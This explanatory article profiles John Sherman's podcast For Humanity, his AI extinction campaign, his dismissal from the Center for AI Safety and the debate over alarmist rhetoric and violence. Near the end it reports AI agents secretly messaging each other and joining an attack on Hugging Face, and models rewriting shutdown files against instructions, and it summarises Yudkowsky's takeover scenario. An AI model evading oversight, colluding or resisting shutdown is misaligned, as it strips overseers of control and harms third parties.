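# John Sherman and the For Humanity podcast: from television reporting to public campaigning on AI extinction risk

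## Sherman's career in journalism and the turn to AI risk in 2023

John Sherman is a former investigative television reporter who runs a video agency in Baltimore. In autumn 2023 he started *For Humanity*, a podcast about the danger that artificial intelligence will kill everyone. He came to the subject from outside AI research and wanted to reach people with no technical background, so his campaign is a test of what happens when someone takes a fear held by specialists to the general public.

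### Television reporting and Storyfarm

Sherman worked in television news from 1998 to 2010, according to the biography on his 2025 page at Manifund, a fundraising website for charitable projects. The biography leaves out where he started. From 2002 he reported for WBAL-TV, the NBC station in Baltimore, according to *Storyfarm New Media LLC*, Bmore Media's short profile of the agency he later ran.

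At WBAL, Sherman made his name investigating pollution. A citizen's tip led the station to Centreville, a small Maryland town whose sewage plant was leaking up to hundreds of thousands of gallons of untreated sewage into the Chesapeake Bay. The town manager ran the plant, and falsified documents hid the leaks. Sherman and his colleagues traced the cover-up to real estate interests. New housing would have overloaded the plant further, and people in town politics stood to profit from it. The investigation won a Peabody, one of the main American prizes for broadcasting. The Peabody Awards' citation for 2004, *Chesapeake Bay Pollution Investigation*, lists Sherman as writer and reporter and credits the station with helping to put the housing boom on hold, drawing in the federal Environmental Protection Agency and contributing to the removal of officials.

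Sherman's duPont-Columbia award, a broadcast journalism prize from Columbia University, was for "Dirty Secret", a series about pollution from a compost plant. *2007 duPont-Columbia Award Winners* lists WBAL-TV as the winner for the series. The company, New Earth Services, composted chicken and crab waste near the bay. In Sherman's account in TVWeek's *WBAL-TV, Baltimore* (2007), a resident told him that the site had large "lagoons" without permits, and about two weeks later, while covering a murder trial, he and his crew aired a first report of more than seven minutes. Federal inspectors visited the next day and followed up with a 14-page letter. Fourteen more parts ran before the end of 2005. Neighbours' drinking wells tested positive for bacteria, and the state eventually closed the company down.

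Press profiles tend to confuse the two investigations. TVWeek and Bmore Media both credit the Peabody to "Dirty Secret", but that series began in August 2005, too late for the 2004 award, and the citation describes only the sewage leaks. The confusion probably arose because both stories were part of a three-year WBAL project on the bay.

In the autumn of 2006, Mike Dunne, writing for the magazine of the Society of Environmental Journalists, asked the finalists for its television award how they made technical stories watchable. Sherman said "You have to distill it as much as you can" and recommended looking for a classic plot with "heroes and villains". He thought environmental stories suited television because viewers can see a beautiful place being spoiled. In 2023, a friend's article about the new podcast for Brockel Press quoted Sherman using the same phrase, promising listeners that they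 would "meet the heroes and villains" of artificial intelligence.

Only part of this method carries over to AI risk. In Centreville, Sherman could film the sewage and check a paper trail, and a named official had to answer for both. Human extinction has not happened, so it cannot be filmed, and the people he would cast as villains mostly dispute that they are causing it. He did carry over at least the expectation that authorities act once the public knows. He told TVWeek that after the compost series the government finally "did what it should have done 10 years before", and two such results give a reporter some reason for that belief.

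Sherman got the idea for Storyfarm from a frustrating online search for a family doctor. He found only old photographs and a few lines of text, and wondered why he could not meet the doctors on video first. Bmore Media reported his view that every website is in effect its own television station. Four years in, the agency had six employees and clients that included the investment firm T. Rowe Price, the Baltimore Museum of Art and the public health school at Johns Hopkins. Beau Kershaw, a photographer on the Centreville reports, became its creative director. Some of the work dealt with painful subjects. In *Video Production for Children's Advocacy Center*, a client review on Clutch, a former sex-crimes prosecutor describes a large production with ten to twenty Storyfarm people present. By 2023 Sherman had been making films for clients for at least as long as he had been a reporter. He knew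 how to find a story and also how to sell one. The second skill belongs to advertising, which has a much weaker duty than journalism to present the other side.

### The article in Time

Existential risk from AI is the risk that advanced AI kills all humans or leaves survivors with no prospect of ever having a decent future. Sherman speaks mainly of extinction. He fears artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual work, unlike a program that can only play chess.

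Specialists had discussed both ideas for years before they reached the newspapers in March 2023. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, and an open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on AGI and its dangers since 2001, declined to sign. He explained why in the TIME article of 29 March that Sherman came across online.

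Yudkowsky complained that the letter understated the danger. It referred to AI with "human-competitive" intelligence, but he thinks the danger begins once AI is smarter than people. Nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, and a laboratory might cross one without noticing.

Yudkowsky expects a smarter machine to be deadly because nobody yet knows how to build one that cares about human beings, though he writes that it is possible in principle. Engineers train such a system rather than write it line by line, and they cannot decode the "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers" that result. Without knowing how to make it care, they would most likely produce a system that does not do what they want and has no concern for living things. It would not need to hate people to kill them, because they would be in the way or useful as raw material: "you are made of atoms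 it can use for something else." It would not need to be conscious either, since Yudkowsky sees the danger in any powerful system that searches hard for ways to bring about a complicated outcome.

He expects humanity to lose such a contest completely, and compares it to a ten-year-old playing a top chess program or the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. He asks readers to picture an alien civilisation that thinks at millions of times human speed and starts out confined to computers, but says it would not stay there. The article gives only one concrete route to catastrophe, in a single sentence: some laboratories make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences, so an AI with an internet connection could have artificial organisms built for it.

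Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause would be far too short. The field took more than sixty years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023. He thought making superhuman AI safe, only in the sense that it does not kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half that time, or about thirty years. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but the first serious failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody to learn from it. He also saw no plan for getting it right the first time. OpenAI had said it intended to have a future AI do the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. By his account, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had no plan at all.

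Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips on which companies train AI), track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training. They would lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to bomb it, even at some risk of nuclear war. The sentence about bombing drew most of the anger. In notes over the next two days, Yudkowsky insisted that he had not proposed a nuclear first strike. He meant that states should destroy the data centre by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and he cited Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 as a precedent. He also wrote that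 he did not expect any government to adopt the plan, and that he expected everyone to die.

The most important passage for a future campaigner may be a less dramatic one about the AI industry. Yudkowsky writes that many AI researchers privately foresee catastrophe but keep working because each believes that others would carry on if they quit. He wants the rest of humanity to step in. His one "tiny flash of hope" was a report from friends that when people outside the industry first hear of the risk, they tend to say that maybe nobody should build AGI, then. If that is true, it is worth talking to people who have never heard the argument.

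The evidence for it in 2023 was thin and mixed. Some of it comes from a thread about the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously. One commenter had sent the article to four friends who did not work on AI. One friend could not see why an AI would want to kill everybody, but trusted the experts that it might and favoured slowing down drastically. Another found the danger intuitive but thought the article was overwrought and its argument was missing steps. The commenter admitted that four clever friends don't represent the public. Still, the second friend has a point about the argument. Not knowing how to make a machine care about people is a good reason to worry that it won't, but it doesn't show that it almost certainly won't. The chess comparison also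 assumes a contest between people and AI without showing why there would be one.

Other people on the thread objected to Yudkowsky's near-certainty. One put the chance of catastrophe below 20 percent, claimed that most AI experts did too, and called the plan "absolutely insane" on those odds. Another argued that anyone whose estimate lies far outside the range of expert opinion should be careful about extreme action based on it. If death is nearly certain, almost anything that might prevent it is worth doing, but at one chance in five or less, a higher risk of nuclear war is very hard to defend. Still, the commenter who gave the lower figure described themselves as "genuinely frightened of AGI" and supported international treaties, so a reader could reject both Yudkowsky's airstrikes and his near-certainty and still be badly shaken.

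One person on the same thread reported breaking down in tears. That kind of response fits Yudkowsky's article, whose emotional centre is an email from his partner about a daughter's lost tooth and the fear that the girl will not get the chance to grow up. He writes that policymakers will act only when they grasp that "their own kids are going to die too."

### Sherman's account of the change

Sherman described his reaction in the Brockel Press piece in November 2023. He called himself "an optimist to my core and a lover of technology" and said this one article had changed his outlook on the future more than he had thought remotely possible. The piece also introduces Yudkowsky as a "universally esteemed" leader in AI safety. The forum thread contradicts that description, since several people who shared the worry thought the article would discredit them. Someone who learned about the field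 from its most pessimistic well-known figure, and took his view for the consensus, would have thought experts were more pessimistic than they were.

On the 2025 Manifund page, Sherman gives a single, different reason: "a desperate effort to save his children's lives."

The two reasons fit together well enough, since the article explains how he came to believe in the danger and his children explain why he could not ignore it. But all of this rests on what Sherman said after the event. The earliest version appeared about eight months after the article, in a friend's post recommending the podcast, and a story of sudden conversion would have made the recommendation more persuasive. Later accounts are consistent with it but vaguer. When the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, hired him in May 2025, its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, said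 he started the podcast after "reading about AI existential risk and becoming alarmed", and did not mention Yudkowsky or TIME. In October 2024 he and the host of the podcast Consistently Candid had compared their experiences of first encountering these arguments, and the summary of that episode, *John Sherman on the psychological experience of learning about x-risk*, names no article either. A month later, the summary of Center Maryland's *The Future of AI with John Sherman* (2024) focused on the risks and the urgency of acting, and did not say how he came to the subject.

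None of these contradicts the first account, and there is no particular reason to doubt that the article affected Sherman strongly. But his account skips the months between the end of March, when he read it, and the autumn, when he had a weekly show on human extinction. It is therefore hard to tell whether the article alone persuaded him or only began a longer course of reading.

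## The launch of For Humanity and the case for warning the general public

Sherman released a 92-second trailer for *For Humanity* on 25 October 2023 and the first full episode, "Please Look Up", five days later. These dates come from the episode list on the podcast's feed, which now belongs to The AI Risk Network, the group of shows Sherman later built around the podcast. In the 50-minute episode, he introduced two unsolved research problems, alignment and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model). He advertised it with the question "How bout we choose not to just all die?" The episode's title is probably a play on *Don't Look Up*, the 2021 film comedy in which people ignore an approaching comet.

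### The format and the promise to listeners

Sherman covered the two problems separately in the next two episodes, each about half an hour long. In the third episode, listeners heard Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and others describe current AI systems as black boxes. The first guest interview, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, came in late November and filled two episodes. Yampolskiy agreed to join an unknown show because, according to The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* notes for September 2026, "We have to try everything." He and Sherman discussed how people keep doing work they think might end humanity, how to talk to children about the risk, and what would follow if the worried researchers were wrong.

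In the show's standard description, Sherman promised that listeners would need no technical background. He would deal "solely" with human extinction from AGI, introduce the "heroes and villains", and explain what people could do to help save humanity. The show later covered other subjects, although the description still includes the word "solely". In August 2024 he talked to an actor about the fight over performers' digital likenesses, and in January 2025 to a children's campaigner about deepfakes, though extinction came up in both conversations. By 2026 his guests included a woman who grieved for her "AI husband" after OpenAI withdrew a model, and a farmers' leader who discussed data centres and dry wells. Episodes also became longer, and by late 2024 most ran well over an hour. One, subtitled "Helping People Understand AI Risk", lasted almost two and a half hours.

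At launch Sherman called the podcast "a real-time, unfolding plan of action", but the notes to the first episodes list no steps for listeners to take. The notes to the fifth and sixth link to the open letter asking for a six-month pause. By autumn 2024 listeners could join Sherman on a video call every Thursday evening, and he sent them to PauseAI, a campaign to halt work on the most powerful systems, for advice on organising locally. That December he went to Washington with two PauseAI campaigners to lobby congressional staff.

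The show began as "An AI Safety Podcast". Philadelphia Magazine's *An A.I. Expert Came to Town and Said We're All Going to Die*, from March 2024, uses that name, and by 12 August 2024 Sherman was titling episodes "An AI Risk Podcast", so he made the change in the spring or summer of that year. The old name stayed in the standard description until October, and The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* listing in one podcast directory still had it when the newest episode was from August 2025. Sherman gave no reason for the change in the show notes. "AI safety" is the name of a research field and can sound reassuring to outsiders, so "risk" suits a warning better. He may also have wanted some distance from the field. In the autumn of 2024, he and Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, discussed why the movement against superintelligence was so small when, by their account, 60 to 80 percent of the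 public opposed building it, and they put much of the blame on the movement's origins.

### Mothers, and a show that is "not journalism"

Sherman devoted episode 7, "Moms Talk AI Extinction Risk" (14 December 2023, 53 minutes), to people with no connection to the field. In the episode notes, he accused "30-something tech dudes" of believing they had permission to "toy with killing our children" and grandchildren not yet born. He wrote that they had no such permission and asked what regular mothers thought.

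Sherman's appeal to mothers rests on a serious idea, that a mother has as much standing as an engineer to judge how much danger from AI her family should have to accept. That is not a technical question, though how likely AI is to kill everyone partly is. But Sherman built the answer into his question. Almost any mother will object to somebody toying with her child's life, and her objection is not evidence of how likely the death is. He also gave the villains an age and a sex, which made the story better but the description less accurate. Sam Altman of OpenAI was 38 at the time, but Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was 47.

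He had done something similar a week earlier in Episode 6, which replayed parts of the Munk Debate on whether AI threatens human existence. At the debate, held in Toronto in June 2023, Tegmark and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that it does, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Sherman renamed the sides "Team Save Us" and "Team Kill Us". He admitted in the notes that the names were his, and gave links for all four speakers. Even if LeCun and Mitchell are wrong about the danger, they did not advocate killing anyone, and a news editor would be unlikely to allow the label "Team Kill Us".

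Starting with this episode, Sherman added a disclaimer: "This podcast is not journalism. But it's not opinion either." He described the show as a string of existing facts that underscores "the unthinkable probable outcome, the end of all life on earth". By August 2024 he was also calling it "a long form public service announcement".

The first half of the disclaimer is honest, since it warns listeners not to expect a reporter's balance. The second half is hard to accept, because calling extinction the *probable* outcome is a judgement, and Sherman's own guests disagreed about it. In September 2024 he brought together Yampolskiy, who put the chance of doom at 99.999 percent, and Liron Shapira, the host of another podcast on the subject, who put it at 50 percent. Sherman's own figure was 75 percent. A public service announcement about seat belts rests on accident statistics, and no comparable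 data exist for AGI. The same notes describe Sherman as a "Peabody Award-winning former journalist", so he was relying on the credibility of journalism just after setting aside its obligations.

Sherman also interviewed people who disagreed with him. In February 2025, for example, he spoke with Jad Tarifi, whose company hopes to see trillions of AGI-driven robots by 2035.

### Why tell everyone?

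Sherman's case for a public warning is strongest when it does not depend on extinction being probable. The heads of leading AI companies have said that the technology might kill everyone, but nobody has asked the people who would die whether they accept that risk. Patients in a drug trial learn the risks and can refuse, and even a very small chance of extinction endangers far more people than any drug trial. Specialists mostly discuss the matter with one another, so families will not hear of it unless someone tells them. If enough families object, companies and governments may have to change course.

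In the spring of 2026 Sherman also argued that the danger is real to Elena Schlossberg, a former school counsellor who had fought data centres in Virginia for twelve years and had not heard the argument laid out before. He told her that the companies admit they do not fully understand or control what they build, and that something designed to learn and explore will not stay inside its guardrails once it is far more intelligent than its overseers. According to The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* notes on the conversation, Schlossberg did not believe that AI would become self-aware. She thought people might come to rely on systems that make mistakes, until one of them set off something irreversible. But she agreed with Sherman about slowing down. Yudkowsky's friends had reported the same reaction from outsiders in 2023, although Schlossberg was easy to persuade because she already wanted to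 stop data centres.

Daniel Roher, a documentary maker who had interviewed Altman, was harder to convince. Sherman asked him why a system a million times smarter than people would accept human control. Roher replied that something so intelligent might just as well become a benevolent guide. Sherman's argument gives a reason to expect people to lose control, but it doesn't address what the system would do afterward. To explain that, he needs Yudkowsky's further claim that a machine indifferent to people would use them up or push them aside.

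Sherman has some evidence of his own on consent. In September 2026 he asked roughly 40 people at an advertising panel, all daily users of AI, whether they would throw the technology "back in the river" and return to life before it. By his account, nearly everyone raised a hand. This was the day after alarming news of a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, and raising a hand had no consequences. Even so, these people saw the benefits of AI every working day.

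The claim that the warning does not reach families looked more plausible in 2023 than it does now. In March 2025 Sherman was still telling Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, that the public did not know about the risk. The institute, which had organised the pause letter, had received more than $650 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, and Sherman asked Aguirre on air for $10 million of it. He said that with that money he could have every street in America discussing the risk over dinner within six months. A year later, at a gathering of PauseAI volunteers in Brussels, he asked why so few people turned up when 80 percent of the public supported the cause. In its *For Humanity* notes for March 2026, The AI Risk Network wrote that "nothing is working," or at least not fast enough. If four in five people already agree and hardly any of them act, repeating the warning may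 not achieve much. Sherman's explanation is that people don't act because they feel powerless.

Sherman sees the fights over data centres as his best evidence against feeling powerless. He argued in 2026 that it is harder to believe the public has no power when a town in Indiana or New Jersey stops one of the largest companies on earth from building. He had also talked to Peter Sparber, who once helped the tobacco industry defeat regulation. Sparber told him that rich industries outlast laws and that only liability and nervous investors would work. By the time of the Brussels trip, Sherman himself described victory as "making unsafe AI bad for business".

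These examples show that ordinary people can make a company change its plans. But people in those towns are mostly angry about water, land and electricity bills, and a company that loses one site can look for another. Several guests have concluded that extinction is the wrong place to start. The journalist Jacob Ward argued on the show in December 2025 that talking only about extinction alienates the public. Philip Trippenbach, a former journalist who plans publicity campaigns about AI risk, pointed out in March 2026 that far more people search Google for AI and jobs, or AI and children, than for AI and extinction. He thought "this isn't fair" might move people more than "we're all going to die". These are objections to the promise Sherman made in his first trailer, to talk about extinction alone, and not to warning the public.

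### Two to ten years

Sherman's main claim in 2023 was that the makers of AI "openly admit" their work could kill all humans "in as soon as 2-10 years". He gave Brockel Press almost the same sentence in the week of the launch. The evidence that AI makers admit the risk is very different from the evidence for the timeline.

Some leaders of AI companies have indeed acknowledged the risk of extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it. Sherman linked to it under dozens of episodes, rightly, because it is his best evidence. But it contains no probability or date. "The makers of AI" is also too broad a description of who made the admission, since it would include LeCun, one of Sherman's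 "Team Kill Us", who was then chief AI scientist at Meta.

Sherman did not name anyone in the notes who had given his date for extinction. OpenAI came closest in July 2023, when it announced a new alignment team and wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and could arrive within the decade. Together, those statements give something like Sherman's range, but OpenAI gave a date only for the technology's arrival. In the same month, Amodei warned the US Senate that in two to three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks, a grave threat but one short of extinction. In September 2025 he gave his best-known estimate, a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI development goes "really, really badly". He attached no date to it either, and such an outcome would not necessarily mean extinction.

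Within three weeks of the launch, Sherman cut his range of two to ten years to "as soon as 2 years", and he used that version for about a year. The podcast's 2026 description again gives two to ten years. Counted from the first episode, that range began in October 2025 and ends in October 2033. Humanity's survival past 2025 does not refute him, because "as soon as" gives only the earliest possibility. But if the range is counted from whenever someone reads the description, the forecast can never be proven wrong.

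In April 2026, Sherman put the chance of doom at 75 to 80 percent on a timeline of two to five years (2028 to 2031). In September, The AI Risk Network reported that his estimate of the chance that AI would kill him had been as high as 85 percent and had just dropped to about 70 percent. The drop came in the week after the Anthropic resignation, when members of Congress were suddenly paying attention. Sherman's guest that week, Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei, put his own chance of being killed by AI below 50 percent.

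Events have made part of the warning more believable than it was in 2023. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research established that, in the summer of 2026, some 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's test system found an unapproved way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research described experiments to Sherman in which models rewrote the file that would have shut them down, sometimes after a direct instruction to allow the shutdown. AI has also advanced quickly enough that a short timetable for AGI no longer sounds eccentric. Ladish also had encouraging news that researchers can now sometimes detect when a model is considering whether it is being tested, so Sherman's statement in episode 3 that "no one has any clue how they work inside" is out of date. These developments bear on whether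 companies can control what they build, but they do not establish when extinction would happen.

### The talk at Malvern

In March 2024 Sherman drove from Baltimore to Microsoft's campus at Malvern, outside Philadelphia, to try the argument on a live audience in a talk called "Thrill Us, Then Kill Us? AI Existential Risk: The Hardest Conversation". Philadelphia Magazine reported that the talk took place "last week". The baseball and basketball news in the same article dates it to Monday 25 March, so Sherman spoke in the week of 18 March.

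Philly.Net, a long-running computing group, hosted the presentation, and most of the audience were programmers rather than the regular people Sherman had in mind for the podcast. They kept interrupting, politely. Some had a different theory of how the catastrophe would happen, others asked whether he had read a particular article, and somebody made the old joke about welcoming our AI overlords. Sherman took it well and dropped the middle of his presentation to finish within two hours.

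He told them that AI would overtake people quickly and without warning, and that it would only have to be clever enough to use what it had to reach its goals, not evil or conscious. He asked them to imagine looking at AI the way ants look at humans. In one scenario, an AI that has decided people are a problem hires some of them over the internet to mix chemicals and gas the rest. In another, which he presented as worse than extinction, an AI makes digital copies of people and tortures them "for trillions of years".

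The reporter could not see why an ultra-efficient superintelligence would bother to torture people for trillions of years, and a machine that cares nothing for people has no obvious reason to. The chemical plot at least follows from Yudkowsky's argument about people being in the way. The torture claim needs a separate argument, and without one it makes the rest of the talk easier to dismiss.

The reporter found the presentation "compelling and alarming" but thought that a subject requiring so much "wild speculation" could never be completely convincing, and advised readers to be somewhat skeptical of Sherman without being outright cynical. Sherman's claim that fewer than 300 people were working on AI safety sobered the reporter most, who suggested increasing that number and passing some laws to regulate the industry.

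## The Center for AI Safety post and the dispute over how to speak about the danger

In May 2025 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made Sherman its Director of Public Engagement and national spokesperson. CAIS had published the 2023 extinction statement, which was his best evidence of the danger. He lost the job within weeks because of things he had said on his show.

### The appointment

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) planned a large campaign around him. Sherman would start a network of new podcasts, some based on humour or "parental instinct", for people outside universities and government. He would make emotional video advertisements, work with influencers and organise in local communities. Dan Hendrycks, then the executive director of CAIS, said Sherman was building a team there to reach everyday people with "a clear, urgent message".

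Sherman said in the same announcement that human extinction from AI "is quite literally your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". He added that companies were building machines they could neither control nor understand, and that "this needs to stop".

The 2023 statement had used very dry language, but two years later CAIS chose to publish that sentence, including its new spokesperson's word "slaughtered", under its own name. CAIS evidently accepted bluntness about how people might die, and the trouble came from Sherman's earlier remarks about how people might respond.

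### The remarks and the dismissal

CAIS dismissed Sherman between 12 May and 5 June 2025, after a compilation of clips from *For Humanity* had circulated. This date range is inferred from The AI Risk Network's episode notes. The notes of 12 May, for an episode with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, still listed Sherman's CAIS title, and in those of 5 June he announced a newly funded nonprofit for communicating extinction risk. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who had been a guest on Sherman's show, made the reason for the dismissal public on X.

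People who argued about the dismissal online disagreed over what Sherman had said. In one account, he predicted that the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood how great the danger was. In another, he said that people *should* do so, and that the laboratories' employees belonged in prison. Neither side gave his exact words. The prediction is more likely, because it matches the reason Shapira gave and because a listener who knew the podcast remembered the passage as a thought experiment in hours of talk. This judgement relies on paraphrases, and a recording could overturn it.

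Even the kinder version was awkward for CAIS. A sociologist could predict that informed people would attack laboratories and mean only that, but Sherman's job was to inform people. His prediction described what would happen if he succeeded, so a listener could easily hear approval in it.

One reader thought the wording of CAIS's comment on X meant either that it was giving in to public pressure or that it had not known Sherman said such things, which it considered grounds for dismissal. Either would reflect poorly on CAIS, given that he had more than sixty episodes online when it hired him.

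Sherman came closest to replying near the end of the 5 June episode, in what the notes call a clear statement on non-violence: "Violence is never OK. Full stop." The notes do not mention the dismissal. He doesn't seem to have held a grudge, since he was still sending listeners to a CAIS petition for AI safety laws in August and September.

### Three views of the dismissal

Sherman's defenders thought he had described a likely reaction and that CAIS had punished him for it. They argued that if the danger is as great as CAIS believes, it is reasonable to expect public fury, and a spokesperson should be free to say so. One compared him to someone who says that if a nuclear accident must happen, a small one would be better, and then sees a clip in which he seems to wish for an accident. They also thought the dismissal was bad publicity, because by acting on the complaint CAIS told everyone it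 was fair.

The main critic did not claim that Sherman had broken the law. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) protects even speech that advocates violence, unless the speaker intends to cause immediate lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. A general prediction about the public falls well outside that exception. But the critic thought the legal test was the wrong one for a public figure, because a broadcaster has to consider what every listener will take from the broadcast, including the few who are unwell or already drawn to violence.

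A third group thought that somebody needed to say such things, but not the spokesperson of an organisation that needs allies. CAIS lobbies for legislation and depends on large donors. One commenter counted perhaps two organisations that talked openly about extinction and were still respectable enough for such donors, CAIS and the Future of Life Institute. A remark that does a podcaster no harm could make potential allies unwilling to work with everybody else at CAIS. This is the most practical of the three positions, and it explains the dismissal even if nobody thinks Sherman is dangerous. It explains the hiring less well, because CAIS had wanted him for talking like an outsider.

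The underlying disagreement between the defenders and the critic was about whether alarming speech makes violence more likely. If it doesn't, CAIS gave up a good communicator for the sake of appearances, but if it does, campaigners have to ask how much less alarming they can be and still get their message across.

### Alarm and violence

On 21 November 2025, a few days after the critic's warning, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, had allegedly assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence before disappearing. Callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI.

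Kirchner had been a guest on *For Humanity*, a connection the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt describes in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. In October 2024, Kirchner appeared in an episode called "Go to Jail to Stop AI" and said that a criminal record doesn't matter if everyone is soon going to be dead. The podcast advertised the episode with his line that he was willing to die for the cause. That December, Sherman released *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a documentary made with Stop AI. It drew about 60,000 views. As late as April 2025, the show notes included an appeal for listeners to support the group.

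After Kirchner vanished, Sherman took down the episode and the film. He also publicly appealed to Kirchner not to use violence, because it "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement".

Kirchner's remark about criminal records shows how alarm could lead to violence. He was defending the blocking of doorways, for which he expected to go to jail, but the same reasoning makes any penalty look small and gives no reason to stop at doorways. Tech Policy Press argues more generally that followers of movements that expect the end of the world, including the Islamic State, come to believe that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. That is a weakness in any campaign built on warnings of imminent extinction. Sherman gave Kirchner an audience and apparently didn't argue with him much, but this doesn't show that Sherman radicalised him. Kirchner had founded Stop AI and begun blockading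 OpenAI before he came on the show.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) dates the most serious attack so far to 10 April 2026. A 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn the building. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and arson, according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026). Police found a manifesto that warned of human extinction by AI and included a threat of murder, as Angelo reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (2026).

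Nobody has shown a link between the suspect and Sherman. The closest anyone came was in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), where Weiss-Blatt brought up *Near Midnight in Suicide City* because Sherman interviews Holly Elmore of PauseAI US in it. Weiss-Blatt did not say that the suspect had seen the film, and granted that Elmore never advocates violence in it. Weiss-Blatt argued that if prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, anxious young followers may turn to extreme action without anybody calling for it.

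That is plausible, and given the manifesto, it is hard to say that fear of extinction had nothing to do with the attack. But a handful of violent cases is not enough to measure how much the warnings raise the risk, because it excludes everyone who heard the same warnings and wrote to Congress or did nothing. A violent person might also have found another cause without the warnings. At about the same time, somebody fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indiana councilman who had backed a data centre, and left a "no data centers" sign on the doorstep that did not mention extinction. Axios saw no clear trend of AI-related violence in April 2026.

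Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, gave Goldman nearly the opposite advice from Weiss-Blatt's. He thought it too easy to lump violent groups together with people who want regulation or a pause. He said the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery, so ignoring the peaceful groups could make things worse. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI made a similar point, saying that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

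The suspect's own contacts with these groups don't fit either theory neatly. He had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, according to the group. On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting there. The rule kept the talk off the forum, but neither the rule nor his contact with peaceful activists prevented the attack he is accused of.

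Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Covarrubias rejected blaming the AI safety community for the attacks but thought it was time to work out how to stop people from drawing extremist ideas from its debates.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said that some of the talk about AI was irresponsible and had consequences. He has an obvious interest in quieter critics, and OpenAI helped start the talk. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls that in 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If Sherman's warnings of extinction are dangerous, so are Altman's, and perhaps more so, since more people believe him.

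But Altman did not predict that crowds would attack laboratories. Sherman could have left out that prediction and still told people everything he believes about AI, which is that it may kill them soon and that its makers admit this. Without the extinction warning, though, he would have no campaign. So the critics have a good case against the remark about the laboratories and a much weaker one against the podcast.

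A speaker who tells people that everyone is about to die owes them some account of why violence doesn't follow. Shapira defended himself and Yudkowsky on this point in a debate about the sentence on bombing data centres. He maintains that he has never called for violence, and that a treaty states enforce by force is structured like any other proposal for international law. This separates governments from vigilantes, but a person who thinks governments have failed may not care. Sherman told Kirchner that violence would fail, which is probably true, since an attack on one executive leaves the companies running and discredits their critics. But that argument invites a desperate listener to look for an attack that would work, so the flat rule Sherman gave in June 2025 is safer.

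### Softer messages

In March 2026 Sherman devoted an episode to how to talk about AI risk "without scaring people away". His guest was Philip Trippenbach, who had spent a decade at the Canadian and British public broadcasters and another decade in corporate communications. Trippenbach is now strategy director of the Seismic Foundation, a group of advertising and public relations professionals who try to get the public to care about AI risk.

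Trippenbach thought that the AI safety movement had been wrong to reject advertising, and that it was a mistake to say the same thing to everyone. In his view, a campaign should divide the public into audiences and approach each through a harm it already worries about. His remarks on what people search for, and on the appeal of "this isn't fair", are part of that plan. He also argued for creating friction over many harms at once to slow the industry down. According to The AI Risk Network's summary, public demand drives policy, and the technology companies spend $400,000 a day lobbying against it.

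The search figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they show what people already wonder about, and people rarely search for a danger nobody has explained to them. But the figures do show where a conversation can start. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI's global organisation, had told Sherman in January that job losses and harm to young people might be the best "on-ramps" to the larger risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise argues that common worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance are connected to the specialists' fear of losing control.

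Whether the softer message obscures the warning about extinction depends on what the campaign wants. If it wants delay, a parent angry about chatbots is as useful as a parent afraid of extinction. But a company can address the smaller complaints, by paying a town for its water or putting age limits on a chatbot, and still build the system that Sherman thinks will kill everyone. People who joined because AI was unfair would then have good reason to leave, so at some point somebody has to tell them about the extinction risk. That same month in Brussels, Sherman debated Max Winga of the campaign group ControlAI on whether to talk first about extinction or about the harms people can already see.

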